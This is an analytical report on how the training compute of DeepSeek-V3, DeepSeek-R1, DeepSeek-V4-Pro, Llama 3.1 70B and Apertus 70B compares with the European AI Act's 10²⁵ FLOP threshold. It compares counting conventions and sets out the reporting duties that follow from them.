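In 58 of the model's 61 layers, the part after attention consists of 257 small networks called experts. One of them processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token. The experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, so skipping most of them removes most of the computation.

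With active parameters, the 6ND shortcut gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With all 671 billion parameters, the formula 6PD gives 5.96 × 10²⁵ operations, 18 times the estimate from active parameters alone and six times the European threshold. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines P as the total number of parameters, but the formula is meant only for dense models, so the annex does not support this larger figure. For DeepSeek-V3, the developer has to count the operations in each pass, which excludes the experts that a token skips.

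The chip hours rule out the larger figure. Even if the chips had run at their 8-bit peak for all 2.788 million chip hours, they would have performed 1.99 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the number the total-parameter formula gives.

### Counting layer by layer

The technical report gives the model's dimensions, so an outsider can replace the shortcut with a full count. One missing dimension, the width of the three layers without experts, is in Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, a blog post that calculates the model's utilisation from public data. For pre-training at a context of 4,096 tokens, the count is:

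| Part of the model | Active parameters (billion) | FLOP per token (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices that prepare and combine the attention inputs | 11.4 | 68.5 |
| Experts, router and the three dense layers | 24.3 | 145.7 |
| Output layer, which scores every word fragment in the vocabulary | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Attention between tokens, relevant pairs only | none | 30.7 |
| Total | 36.6 | 250.4 |

Over 14.8 trillion tokens this comes to 3.71 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13% more than the shortcut.

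Attention accounts for the whole difference, which is larger than the rule of thumb for standard transformers predicts. For DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168 and this context length, the rule *n*/(12*d*) gives 4.8%, but attention adds 14% to the parameter-based count. In a standard transformer, the combined width of the attention heads equals the model's width. DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads have a combined width of 24,576 for comparing tokens and 16,384 for adding up the results. DeepSeek compresses the stored attention data to save memory, but the model still makes the comparisons at full width in training. The experts reduce the work in the rest of each layer but not in attention, so the shortcut misses a larger share of the compute here than it did for Llama 3.1 405B.

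DeepSeek's own figures agree with this count. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the hardware by the company's engineers, puts the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for a context of 4,096. There is some reason to doubt the paper's table, because its figure for a dense 72-billion-parameter model is 394 billion, lower than the 432 billion that the shortcut gives. But the paper's speed measurements support its figure for DeepSeek-V3. The 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day at 385 trillion FLOP per second each, which works out at 250 billion FLOP per token.

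Baobao Algorithm Notes gets slightly lower totals. The post reports a utilisation of 37.2% from its original script (3.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP), 36.2% after a correction (3.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and 39.0% as an upper estimate (3.70 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Its printed formulas, applied with nine experts per token, give 250 billion FLOP per token, which yields the highest of the three totals. The lower values probably come from the script's unit conversions, which the post mentions correcting.

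Pre-training takes 4.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the count includes every pair of tokens instead of only the relevant half. Zhao and colleagues report their chip speeds both ways, as 385 trillion FLOP per second with the relevant pairs and 432 trillion with all of them. The chips, software and running time were the same, so the 12% difference comes only from the counting method. The relevant-pairs figure needs no further deduction because DeepSeek, unlike Meta, let tokens attend to other documents in the same sequence.

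None of these totals includes the multi-token-prediction module, an extra layer that predicts the token after the next one during training so that each position in the text yields more training signal. The module has its own attention and experts and uses the output layer a second time. By the same method, it takes 10.2 billion FLOP per token, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in all, which raises the pre-training total to 3.86 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

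The module is hard to treat as a separate auxiliary model under a rule that counts all compute contributing to capabilities. Its error signal updates the main model's parameters, and DeepSeek found that it improved the model's performance. A developer could still argue for leaving it out, because users can discard it and run the main model alone, and the European rules exempt the training of auxiliary models. The module accounts for 4% of the total, so leaving it out would be within the Frontier Model Forum's 5% tolerance.

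To save memory, DeepSeek discarded the results of some attention matrices and recomputed them in the backward pass. This added under 3% to the compute, so MFU and HFU are almost the same.

### Peak speed and utilisation have to match

The hardware formula uses the H800's peak speed. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 resembles the H100 except for slower 64-bit arithmetic and slower links between chips, neither of which affects the peak for the formats DeepSeek used. Their reported MFU of 38.94% at 385 trillion FLOP per second implies a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, the same as the H100's. The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion, and the H800's should be the same.

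According to the same post, data sheets list speeds "with sparsity", which are twice as high but apply only when half the entries of a matrix are zero in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. DeepSeek-V3 is sparse in a different sense, because it skips whole experts and multiplies the active ones in full. Someone who mistakenly used the 8-bit speed with sparsity for DeepSeek-V3 and assumed 50% utilisation would get 1.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the European threshold.

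With the disclosed MFU and the matching 16-bit peak, the pre-training hours give 3.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the layer-by-layer count for the main model. The two methods differed more for Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because Meta's chip hours included time when the chips made no progress. DeepSeek's hours probably exclude such time, because DeepSeek seems to have calculated them from the training speed rather than read them from a log. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, which over 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2,664,000. At the speed that Zhao and colleagues measured, 2,048 chips would need 2.667 million chip hours for the same tokens, so the reported total leaves no time for interruptions.

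The agreement between the two methods therefore shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but it is weak evidence about what happened in the data centre. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved state, so any missing hours are more likely to be idle time, which adds no operations, than repeated training.

Without a disclosed utilisation, an outsider might assume 50%, the figure in the Commission's worked examples. The result depends on which peak speed goes with it. The table applies three peak speeds to all 2.788 million hours:

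| Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation DeepSeek achieved against that peak | Total with that utilisation | Total with an assumed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 989 (16-bit) | 38.9% | 3.87 × 10²⁴ | 4.96 × 10²⁴ |
| About 1,720 (DeepSeek's mixture) | 22.4% | 3.87 × 10²⁴ | 8.63 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,979 (8-bit) | 19.5% | 3.87 × 10²⁴ | 9.93 × 10²⁴ |

The middle row most closely matches what DeepSeek did. The company ran the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic but kept attention, the router and the output layer at higher precision because they are more sensitive to rounding. If all the other matrices used 8-bit numbers, about 85% of the main model's operations were 8-bit. The peak for this mixture is about 1,720 trillion FLOP per second, which is the overall speed of a chip that runs each part at its own peak.

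The choice of peak doesn't affect the total in the third column, because the utilisation changes to offset it. The last column changes only the peak, which doubles the total to 9.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.7% below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding the 8-bit peak up to 2,000 trillion FLOP per second would put the total above the threshold.

The 50% utilisation doesn't apply to 8-bit training because faster arithmetic speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a chip spends half its time multiplying at its peak 16-bit speed and the other half waiting for data, so its utilisation is 50%. If it switches to 8-bit numbers, the multiplications take half as long, but the waiting takes as long as before. Training takes 75% of the original time, and utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak is 33%.

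DeepSeek's chips had a lot of such work. A mixture-of-experts model has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for this traffic. In the measurements by Zhao and colleagues, chips also spent about 10% of the time idle, waiting for other chips to finish their layers. 8-bit numbers cover such a small range that the software has to rescale them in small groups, which takes time outside the fast multiplication circuits. *Memory*, an independent analysis of how the model fits on these chips, therefore calls it optimistic to assume that 8-bit operations take half as long as 16-bit ones.

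DeepSeek measured its model FLOP utilisation (MFU) against the hardware's 16-bit peak, even though most of the arithmetic was 8-bit. A reader who knows about the 8-bit training and combines the published MFU of 38.9% with the 8-bit peak gets 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct result. Combining the 8-bit utilisation of 19.5% with the 16-bit peak gives 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the correct result.

The high figure has some support from Erben and colleagues, who advise using the smallest format's peak speed as a "conservative baseline", since a regulator looking for risky models would rather examine one too many than miss one. But this advice is for chips that run several jobs in different formats at once, such as 16-bit training alongside 8-bit use of a finished model, when the available measurements can't separate the jobs. DeepSeek-V3's training was a single job in mixed formats, for which they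 suggest looking at the matrix multiplications and using a peak that represents the training phase.

For DeepSeek-V3 that still points towards the 8-bit peak, so the peak in the last row of the table is reasonable and the error is in the assumed 50% utilisation. Erben and colleagues consider 20% to 60% typical, which at the 8-bit peak gives 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator that knew only the chip hours would have had good reason to ask DeepSeek for a more detailed count. Once the architecture and the utilisation are public, the 50% estimate of 9.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP is no longer defensible. Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer could report it only if the true total were at least 6.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

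The 8-bit format doesn't lower the count either, because the European rules count all operations equally, regardless of precision. It did save DeepSeek time and memory.

### Context extension and post-training

After pre-training, DeepSeek lengthened the context in two phases of 1,000 steps, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Each phase processed about 63 billion tokens. At these lengths attention takes more computation than all the parameters do, and in the second phase it takes more than four times as much. The two phases add only about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP because they cover less than 1% of the tokens. If the chips had run at the pre-training utilisation, the 119,000 chip hours would give 1.65 × 10²³ FLOP. The difference suggests that the chips ran less efficiently on long texts, but it is too small to change the total much.

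Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. The 5,000 GPU-hours add about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2%, if they ran at the pre-training speed.

The reported GPU hours may not cover all the compute that the European rules count. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to generate some of the training examples. The rules exclude the compute used to train that model but include the compute used to generate the examples, unless the examples are publicly accessible. If the R1 model has 37 billion active parameters, it would have to generate more than 500 billion tokens to add 1% to DeepSeek-V3's total. At pre-training speed, the chips could have trained on only about 28 billion tokens in the 5,000 GPU hours spent on post-training, so DeepSeek would have had to discard almost all of the generated text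 for the addition to reach 1%.

### The band and the thresholds

| Method | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.29 × 10²⁴ |
| Layer by layer, main model, pre-training only | 3.71 × 10²⁴ |
| The same with the multi-token-prediction module | 3.86 × 10²⁴ |
| The same with context extension and post-training | 3.97 × 10²⁴ |
| The same with all token pairs instead of the relevant ones | 4.51 × 10²⁴ |
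| All chip hours at the disclosed MFU, relevant pairs | 3.87 × 10²⁴ |
| All chip hours at the disclosed MFU, all pairs | 4.34 × 10²⁴ |
| All chip hours at an assumed 50% of the 16-bit peak | 4.96 × 10²⁴ |
| All chip hours at an assumed 50% of the 8-bit peak | 9.93 × 10²⁴ |
| 6ND with all parameters | 5.96 × 10²⁵ |

The outside band runs from 3.29 × 10²⁴ to 4.51 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a spread of 1.37. It excludes the last three rows because the first two use an assumed utilisation instead of the disclosed one, and the third counts operations that never took place. The 16-bit figure with 50% utilisation is only 25% above the best-supported total of 3.97 × 10²⁴, and an outsider could reasonably have used it before DeepSeek published its utilisation in May 2025. Including it would widen the spread to 1.51.

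Using 3.97 × 10²⁴ in place of DeepSeek's own logs gives a reporting band of 3.1 × 10²⁴ to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Every figure in either band is above the Commission's 10²³ criterion for general-purpose models and below its 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, so the choice among defensible conventions doesn't change the model's status in Europe. Every figure is also far below the American threshold of 10²⁶. DeepSeek would have had to train this architecture on about 38 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes much closer to 10²⁵.

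### What reinforcement learning adds for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. The European count includes the compute used to train inherited weights, so R1 starts at about 3.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its own training would have to add 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the threshold.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pre-training. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If a frozen reference model also reads the token, as is common, that adds two more. Excluding attention, these ten operations per parameter come to 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. To reach the threshold, R1 would have had to generate and train on 16 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek-V3's whole pre-training data set.

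If reinforcement learning ran at the pre-training speed, every 100,000 H800 hours would add 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.5% of the inherited total. The real figure is probably lower, because much of the time goes into generating answers one token at a time. During generation, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the chips spend most of their time fetching data from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour. Even at the full pre-training speed, R1 would need 4.4 million hours of reinforcement learning to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 89 days on all 2,048 chips, and over one and a half times the chip time used to pre-train the model R1 started from.

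## DeepSeek-V4-Pro: a count just under the European threshold

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the larger of two language models that DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026 with downloadable weights. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture of experts. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The 6ND shortcut gives a training compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Details of the count that did not affect whether Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 crossed the threshold can therefore decide whether this model does. Most of them raise the total, and a fuller count comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

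DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the parameter counts and puts the training data for V4-Pro at 33 trillion tokens. The abstract's figure of "more than 32T" covers both V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, which was trained on 32 trillion, so 33 trillion is the better figure for V4-Pro. DeepSeek's April model card (2026) gives the same parameter counts. Neither the report's account of pre-training nor the text of the card gives chip hours or a total number of operations, so an outsider can't use the hardware formula and has to count operations from the architecture.

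### How much each small choice changes

The shortcut gives

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² = 9.70 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 32 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reaching the European threshold would take 6.3% more computation. With 33 trillion tokens, it would take 3.1% more, which is within the 5% error that the Frontier Model Forum tolerates.

The table starts from 9.70 × 10²⁴ and changes one thing at a time:

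| Choice | Change | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion | −3.0% | 9.41 × 10²⁴ |
| Active parameters anywhere between 48.5 and 49.5 billion | ±1.0% | 9.60 to 9.80 × 10²⁴ |
| Tokens anywhere between 32.5 and 33.5 trillion | ±1.5% | 9.56 to 9.85 × 10²⁴ |
| Input embedding table subtracted | −1.9% | 9.52 × 10²⁴ |
| Optimiser's matrix multiplications added | +0.8% | 9.78 × 10²⁴ |
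| Multi-token-prediction layer added | +3.7% | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |
| Attention to the last 128 tokens added | +2.1% | 9.90 × 10²⁴ |
| All attention added, texts of 4,096 tokens | +6.3% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
| All attention added, texts of 65,536 tokens | +16% | 1.13 × 10²⁵ |

Rounding alone can't bring the count up to the European threshold of 10²⁵. Even if both published figures were rounded down as far as possible, the total would be 9.95 × 10²⁴.

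The input embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. The chip looks up one row of the table without multiplying anything, so a careful compute count leaves the table out. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives the vocabulary as 129,280 entries, which at the model's width of 7,168 makes a table of 0.93 billion parameters. The published count of 49 billion active parameters seems to exclude the table already, so subtracting it would probably be a mistake. The matrices in the published architecture add up to 48.8 billion active parameters without the table and 49.8 billion with it, and DeepSeek would have rounded the second figure to 50 billion.

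The optimiser is the procedure that turns error signals into changes to the parameters. It usually takes a negligible share of the compute, but DeepSeek used an optimiser called Muon, which puts the proposed change to each matrix through ten rounds of matrix multiplication at every training step. It does this for all 385 experts in each layer, however few tokens each expert processed. If the software works along the shorter side of each matrix, this takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per step. At the largest batch size, 94.4 million tokens, the run had about 350,000 steps, for a total of 8 × 10²² FLOP. This compute counts under the European annex because it contributes directly to parameter updates.

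The multi-token-prediction layer is the only item outside attention that can push the shortcut's total over the threshold by itself. DeepSeek kept the layer's configuration from DeepSeek-V3, and in V4-Pro it uses about 11 billion FLOP per token, or 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP over the whole run. Whether developers may leave this layer out as an auxiliary model made no practical difference for DeepSeek-V3, but for V4-Pro the total is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP without it and 1.01 × 10²⁵ with it.

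Another addition comes from DeepSeek's method for stopping sudden jumps in the training error. When one occurred, the software returned to a slightly earlier point in training and chose the experts for each token with a slightly older copy of the parameters, which takes an extra forward pass. A forward pass is a third of a full pass, so running in this mode for 9% of the training would close the shortcut's gap. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible, which suggests a much smaller share. The annex exempts recomputation that saves memory, but this pass has a different purpose. The annex doesn't mention training steps repeated after going back.

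### Counting attention

DeepSeek redesigned attention for V4 so that the model could handle texts of a million tokens. About half of the 61 layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, and a small component called an indexer selects at most 1,024 of these entries for each token to attend to. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Every layer also attends to the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

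A token therefore makes far fewer comparisons than in DeepSeek-V3, but each one takes more compute. V4-Pro has 128 attention heads with a width of 512, or 65,536 in total, nine times the width of the model. Comparing a token with one entry and adding up the result takes 262,144 FLOP in the forward pass and three times that in training. For sequences of 4,096 tokens, the length at which training began, the count is:

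| Part of the model | Active parameters (billion) | FLOP per token (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and router | 28.4 | 170.3 |
| Matrices around attention and connections between layers | 19.5 | 117.3 |
| Output layer | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Attention between tokens, relevant pairs only | none | 18.5 |
| Total | 48.8 | 311.6 |

Over 33 trillion tokens, this comes to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. That total excludes the multi-token-prediction layer, the optimiser and any later training.

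This figure assumes that every sequence is one continuous text. DeepSeek packed several documents into a sequence and, unlike in DeepSeek-V3, stopped tokens from attending to other documents, so shorter documents require less computation for attention. At the lower limit, where attention reaches back only 128 tokens, the main model's total is 9.87 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵ once documents are about 1,350 tokens long, or roughly a thousand words. DeepSeek doesn't publish the lengths of its documents, but says it particularly emphasized long ones such as scientific papers.

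Sequence length moves the estimate in the other direction. DeepSeek lengthened the sequences from 4,096 tokens to about 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million, but didn't state how many tokens V4-Pro processed at each length. V4-Flash attended to all entries for the first trillion tokens and began selecting them at a length of 64,000. DeepSeek used selection for most of that model's training, so most of the training ran on sequences of at least 64,000 tokens. V4-Pro had a longer initial stage, of unstated length, but otherwise followed the same plan.

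If all of V4-Pro's training had used continuous texts of 65,536 tokens, the main model would have taken 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to an upper limit for that length, because most documents are much shorter. At a million tokens, attention and the indexer together take more compute than all the parameters. Each trillion tokens of continuous text at that length would add about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to the count for 4,096-token texts, as much as the shortcut's gap.

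### The specialist models

DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and for different amounts of reasoning. Each one started from the base model and went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of them into one model by distillation, in which a student model is trained to match the outputs of its teachers. The student generates an answer, a specialist computes its own probability for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

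The annex to the European Commission's guidelines treats the parts of this process differently:

| Part of the process | Treatment under the annex |
|---|---|
| Training the specialists | Developers may leave it out, as the training of parent models used in distillation |
| Answers that the specialists wrote during their own training | Unclear, but most naturally part of that training |
| Answers that the student wrote during distillation | Counts, including discarded answers, unless the data is publicly accessible |
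| Specialists' forward passes over those answers | Counts, because the result directly determines the parameter updates |
| Training behind the weights that the student started from | Counts |

DeepSeek can defend leaving out the specialists' training because the exclusion applies without conditions, even where the parent and the finished model are the same. There is also a plausible argument for counting it. The general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and DeepSeek trained the specialists to supply skills to the final model, so their training resembles an ordinary stage of fine-tuning split into parallel parts.

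The exclusion makes the total depend on how a developer combines its models. If DeepSeek had averaged the specialists' weights, the annex's rule on reused weights would have required it to count the training of every specialist. DeepSeek used distillation instead because it considers merging weights worse for performance. Its description of the method does not specify whether the student started from the base model or from one of the specialists. The pre-training counts in either case, but a specialist's training also counts if the student started from that specialist.

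DeepSeek doesn't publish the number of tokens in either stage, but the compute per token can be estimated. Each distillation token takes ten operations per active parameter, or 4.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP for V4-Pro, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 but with the specialist in place of the reference model. This assumes one specialist per answer, which fits DeepSeek's description of sorting the training examples by teacher. Distillation on about 610 billion tokens would bring the shortcut's estimate up to the European threshold. The specialists' own reinforcement learning takes about as much compute per token, so if there were ten specialists, each would need to generate and train on about 60 billion tokens to have the same effect.

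The only available hint about the scale of V4-Pro's post-training is weak, and comes from an unofficial comparison page titled *DeepSeek V4*. The page puts post-training for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and includes a guess that V4 is on a comparable scale. If V4-Pro's post-training took 10% of its pre-training compute, it would add about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that would take the shortcut's total over the threshold. But the page's figure is for cost, not compute. We also don't know how much of the post-training compute went into the specialists, which DeepSeek may leave out of its count, and how much went into the final distillation, which it must include.

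### The August version

The technical report describes the preview, but DeepSeek made a further version generally available in August 2026. SemiAnalysis lists an added module, DSpark, which speeds up answers by drafting several tokens at once for the main model to check. The technical report for a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes training such a module separately, after the main network's pre-training. If DeepSeek did the same for V4-Pro, the module probably added little compute. Even if every training token for the module needed a fresh forward pass through the main model, it would take about 3 trillion tokens to close the gap between the shortcut's estimate and the European threshold.

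It is also unclear whether DeepSeek trained the main model further between April and August. Any further training would count towards the European total, and just over a trillion more tokens would raise even the shortcut's figure to 10²⁵.

### The band around the threshold

| What the count includes, for 33 trillion tokens | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 9.70 × 10²⁴ |
| Main model, attention to the last 128 tokens only | 9.87 × 10²⁴ |
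| The same with the multi-token-prediction layer and the optimiser | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
| The same with all attention, texts of 4,096 tokens | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| The same with all attention, texts of 65,536 tokens | 1.17 × 10²⁵ |
| The same with post-training at an assumed 10% | 1.29 × 10²⁵ |

The outside band runs from 9.70 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a spread of 1.2. It leaves out the last row, which depends on the unofficial page. The band crosses the European threshold, so the choice of convention determines whether V4-Pro exceeds it. DeepSeek-V3 had a wider spread, 1.37, but its estimates were all on the same side of that threshold. All the estimates for V4-Pro are above the 10²³ criterion for general-purpose models and far below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

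The evidence favours a total above 10²⁵ FLOP. A full count stays below that only if it leaves out the multi-token-prediction layer and assumes that most documents were short. Even in the limiting case for attention, adding the optimiser brings the total within about 5 × 10²² FLOP of the threshold, and the final distillation would close that gap after roughly 95 billion tokens. The best-supported figure is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, but it relies on an outsider's reconstruction of the architecture and on document lengths that only DeepSeek knows.

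DeepSeek could still report the shortcut's figure as an estimate. If the true total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, the 30% margin allows any reported figure from 8.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.57 × 10²⁵. But using the margin probably wouldn't remove the company's duties if its own logs recorded more than 10²⁵.

Under the guidelines, developers are also expected to estimate the total before the large training run begins and to notify the Commission once they can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. A developer that planned to train 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens would have had 3% of the threshold left for attention and everything after pre-training. That developer would have struggled to argue that it didn't foresee crossing.

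Developers report the total to two significant figures in their notifications. Just below 10²⁵, reportable values are 10²³ apart, so 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴ remain distinct. Just above it, the gap is ten times larger. A developer would report 1.03 × 10²⁵ as 1.0 × 10²⁵, and readers could not tell from that figure that the model exceeded the threshold. Since the Act applies to totals "greater than" 10²⁵, the developer has to compare the total with the threshold before rounding it.

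### What crossing changes for an open model

The European Commission's guidelines describe an exemption from the duty to draw up technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on a model. To qualify, a model must be released under a free and open-source licence, must not be monetised, and must have its weights, architecture and information on use published. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence and published the weights and a detailed account of the architecture. The monetisation condition is the most open to dispute, because DeepSeek also offers the model through its own API.

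Below the threshold, the developer of a model that meets the conditions for the exemption has two main duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content. Above it, the exemption no longer applies, and the developer must also meet the duties for systemic risk. Crossing the threshold adds less work for the developer of a closed model, who already has to write the documentation.

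Some of these duties are also harder to meet for an open model. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. DeepSeek can change the version it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall or alter copies that others have downloaded. Developers of open models therefore have to do much of the work of reducing risk before release, which is one reason it matters whether they expect to cross the threshold.

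DeepSeek could also notify the Commission and argue that V4-Pro does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission considers benchmark results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, but it doesn't accept safety measures as grounds for an exception. The argument would have some substance, because the excess is small and the company, in *DeepSeek-V4*, puts the model's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models. But DeepSeek also reports better results on standard reasoning tests than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were themselves recent models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, so a total of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would not guarantee that V4-Pro avoids the duties.

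### What DeepSeek and the Commission have disclosed

Neither DeepSeek nor the Commission appears to have stated publicly whether V4-Pro is a model with systemic risk. In its model card, DeepSeek calls V4 "a general-purpose AI model", the Act's term, but does not mention systemic risk. DeepSeek also lists model dependencies as "N/A", which suggests that V4-Pro did not start from an earlier model's weights and has no inherited compute to add.

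DeepSeek released the model after August 2025, so the transition period for older models doesn't cover it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request technical documentation, run evaluations and demand corrections. The office could therefore ask DeepSeek for the figures that outsiders lack.

It may already have done so. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October, the Commission is reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. It sent the requests in late August, some of them to Chinese companies, but hasn't named the recipients. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company broke the rules or that its model is above the threshold.

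According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and confidential business information. No such list seems to be public as of October 2026. Even when one appears, the absence of V4-Pro would not prove that its total is below 10²⁵, since the Commission may have accepted an argument for an exception or may not yet know the figure.

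## Llama 3.1 70B and Apertus 70B: GPU hours against token counts

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on small choices within one method. For Llama 3.1 70B and Apertus 70B, it can depend on the choice of method. Both are dense models with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND shortcut gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each. At 50% utilisation, the value in the Commission's worked examples, the developers' published GPU hours give 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.07 × 10²⁵ for Apertus 70B.

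Llama 3.1 70B is a smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) publicly released Apertus 70B in September 2025, along with its training code and the scripts to rebuild its training data. The two models have almost identical architectures, each with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 attention heads. In each layer's feed-forward block, Llama has three matrices with an inner dimension of 28,672 and Apertus has two with 43,008, which gives the same number of parameters. Compute per token therefore differs almost only in attention, because Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens and the Swiss team on sequences of 4,096.

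### Two totals for Llama 3.1 70B

Meta's model card, as reproduced by Microsoft Azure, lists "15T+" training tokens and 7.0 million H100 hours for the 70B model. The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed, while the card's figure could in principle be the size of the data set. Meta gave the number processed in its April 2024 announcement of Llama 3, the version before 3.1, where it wrote that it had trained the 8B and 70B models on up to 15 trillion tokens.

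| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Average utilisation it implies over 7.0 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6.30 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| With attention at 8,192 tokens, relevant pairs only | 6.78 × 10²⁴ | 27% |
| With attention at 8,192 tokens, all pairs | 7.27 × 10²⁴ | 29% |
| Relevant pairs only, with a long-context stage on top | 7.53 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| GPU hours at an assumed 30% | 7.48 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| GPU hours at an assumed 40% | 9.97 × 10²⁴ | 40% |
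| GPU hours at 41%, the utilisation of the 405B model | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 41% |
| GPU hours at an assumed 50% | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 50% |

The fourth row assumes that Meta extended the 70B model's context with about 800 billion tokens, as many as it used for the 405B model, all in sequences of the full 131,072 tokens. That is close to an upper limit, because Meta lengthened the larger model's context in stages.

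The threshold corresponds to a utilisation of 40.1%, and Meta's published figures for the 405B model range from 38% to 43%. An outsider could reasonably apply one of these figures to the 70B model, since Meta trained both on the same type of chip, but the resulting compute estimate could be above or below the threshold.

In its announcement, Meta reported a speed of over 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU in its most efficient setup, on 16,000 GPUs. At exactly 400 trillion, 7.0 million GPU hours give 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A copy of Meta's earlier model card on Hugging Face lists 6.4 million GPU hours for the April version of the 70B model, which give 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same speed. The reported speed is probably for the 405B model, which Meta was still training at the time, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 400 trillion for that model on 16,384 GPUs.

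### Why the average utilisation is only about 25%

The shortcut's total implies an average utilisation of 25%, compared with 35% for the 405B model. At 35%, Meta would have needed about 5.1 million GPU hours for the 70B model, which leaves 1.9 million hours unexplained.

Extra tokens are an unlikely explanation for the gap. Meta would have had to train on about 22 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP, counting attention, and that is well above what "15T+" suggests.

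The long-context stage doesn't explain the gap either. The April model had no such stage, and its 6.4 million hours imply an average utilisation of only 28% with the shortcut. But the stage may account for the 600,000-hour difference between the two versions. If Meta made the July model by extending the April one with 800 billion tokens, the extra hours imply a utilisation of 25% to 35%, depending on how long the texts were. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains in a footnote that Meta had trained the April models on multilingual data even though it intended them for English only, which hints that the two versions share their pre-training.

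A slower network is also a weak explanation for the low utilisation. Meta trained the smaller models over a different type of network from the 405B model, but says it tuned both to perform equally well. Recomputing activations could explain more, but Meta avoided it at this sequence length even for the 405B model, which needs far more memory. If Meta did recompute all activations for the 70B model, the chips performed a third more operations than 6ND, and a utilisation of 25% in useful operations would be 34% in executed ones.

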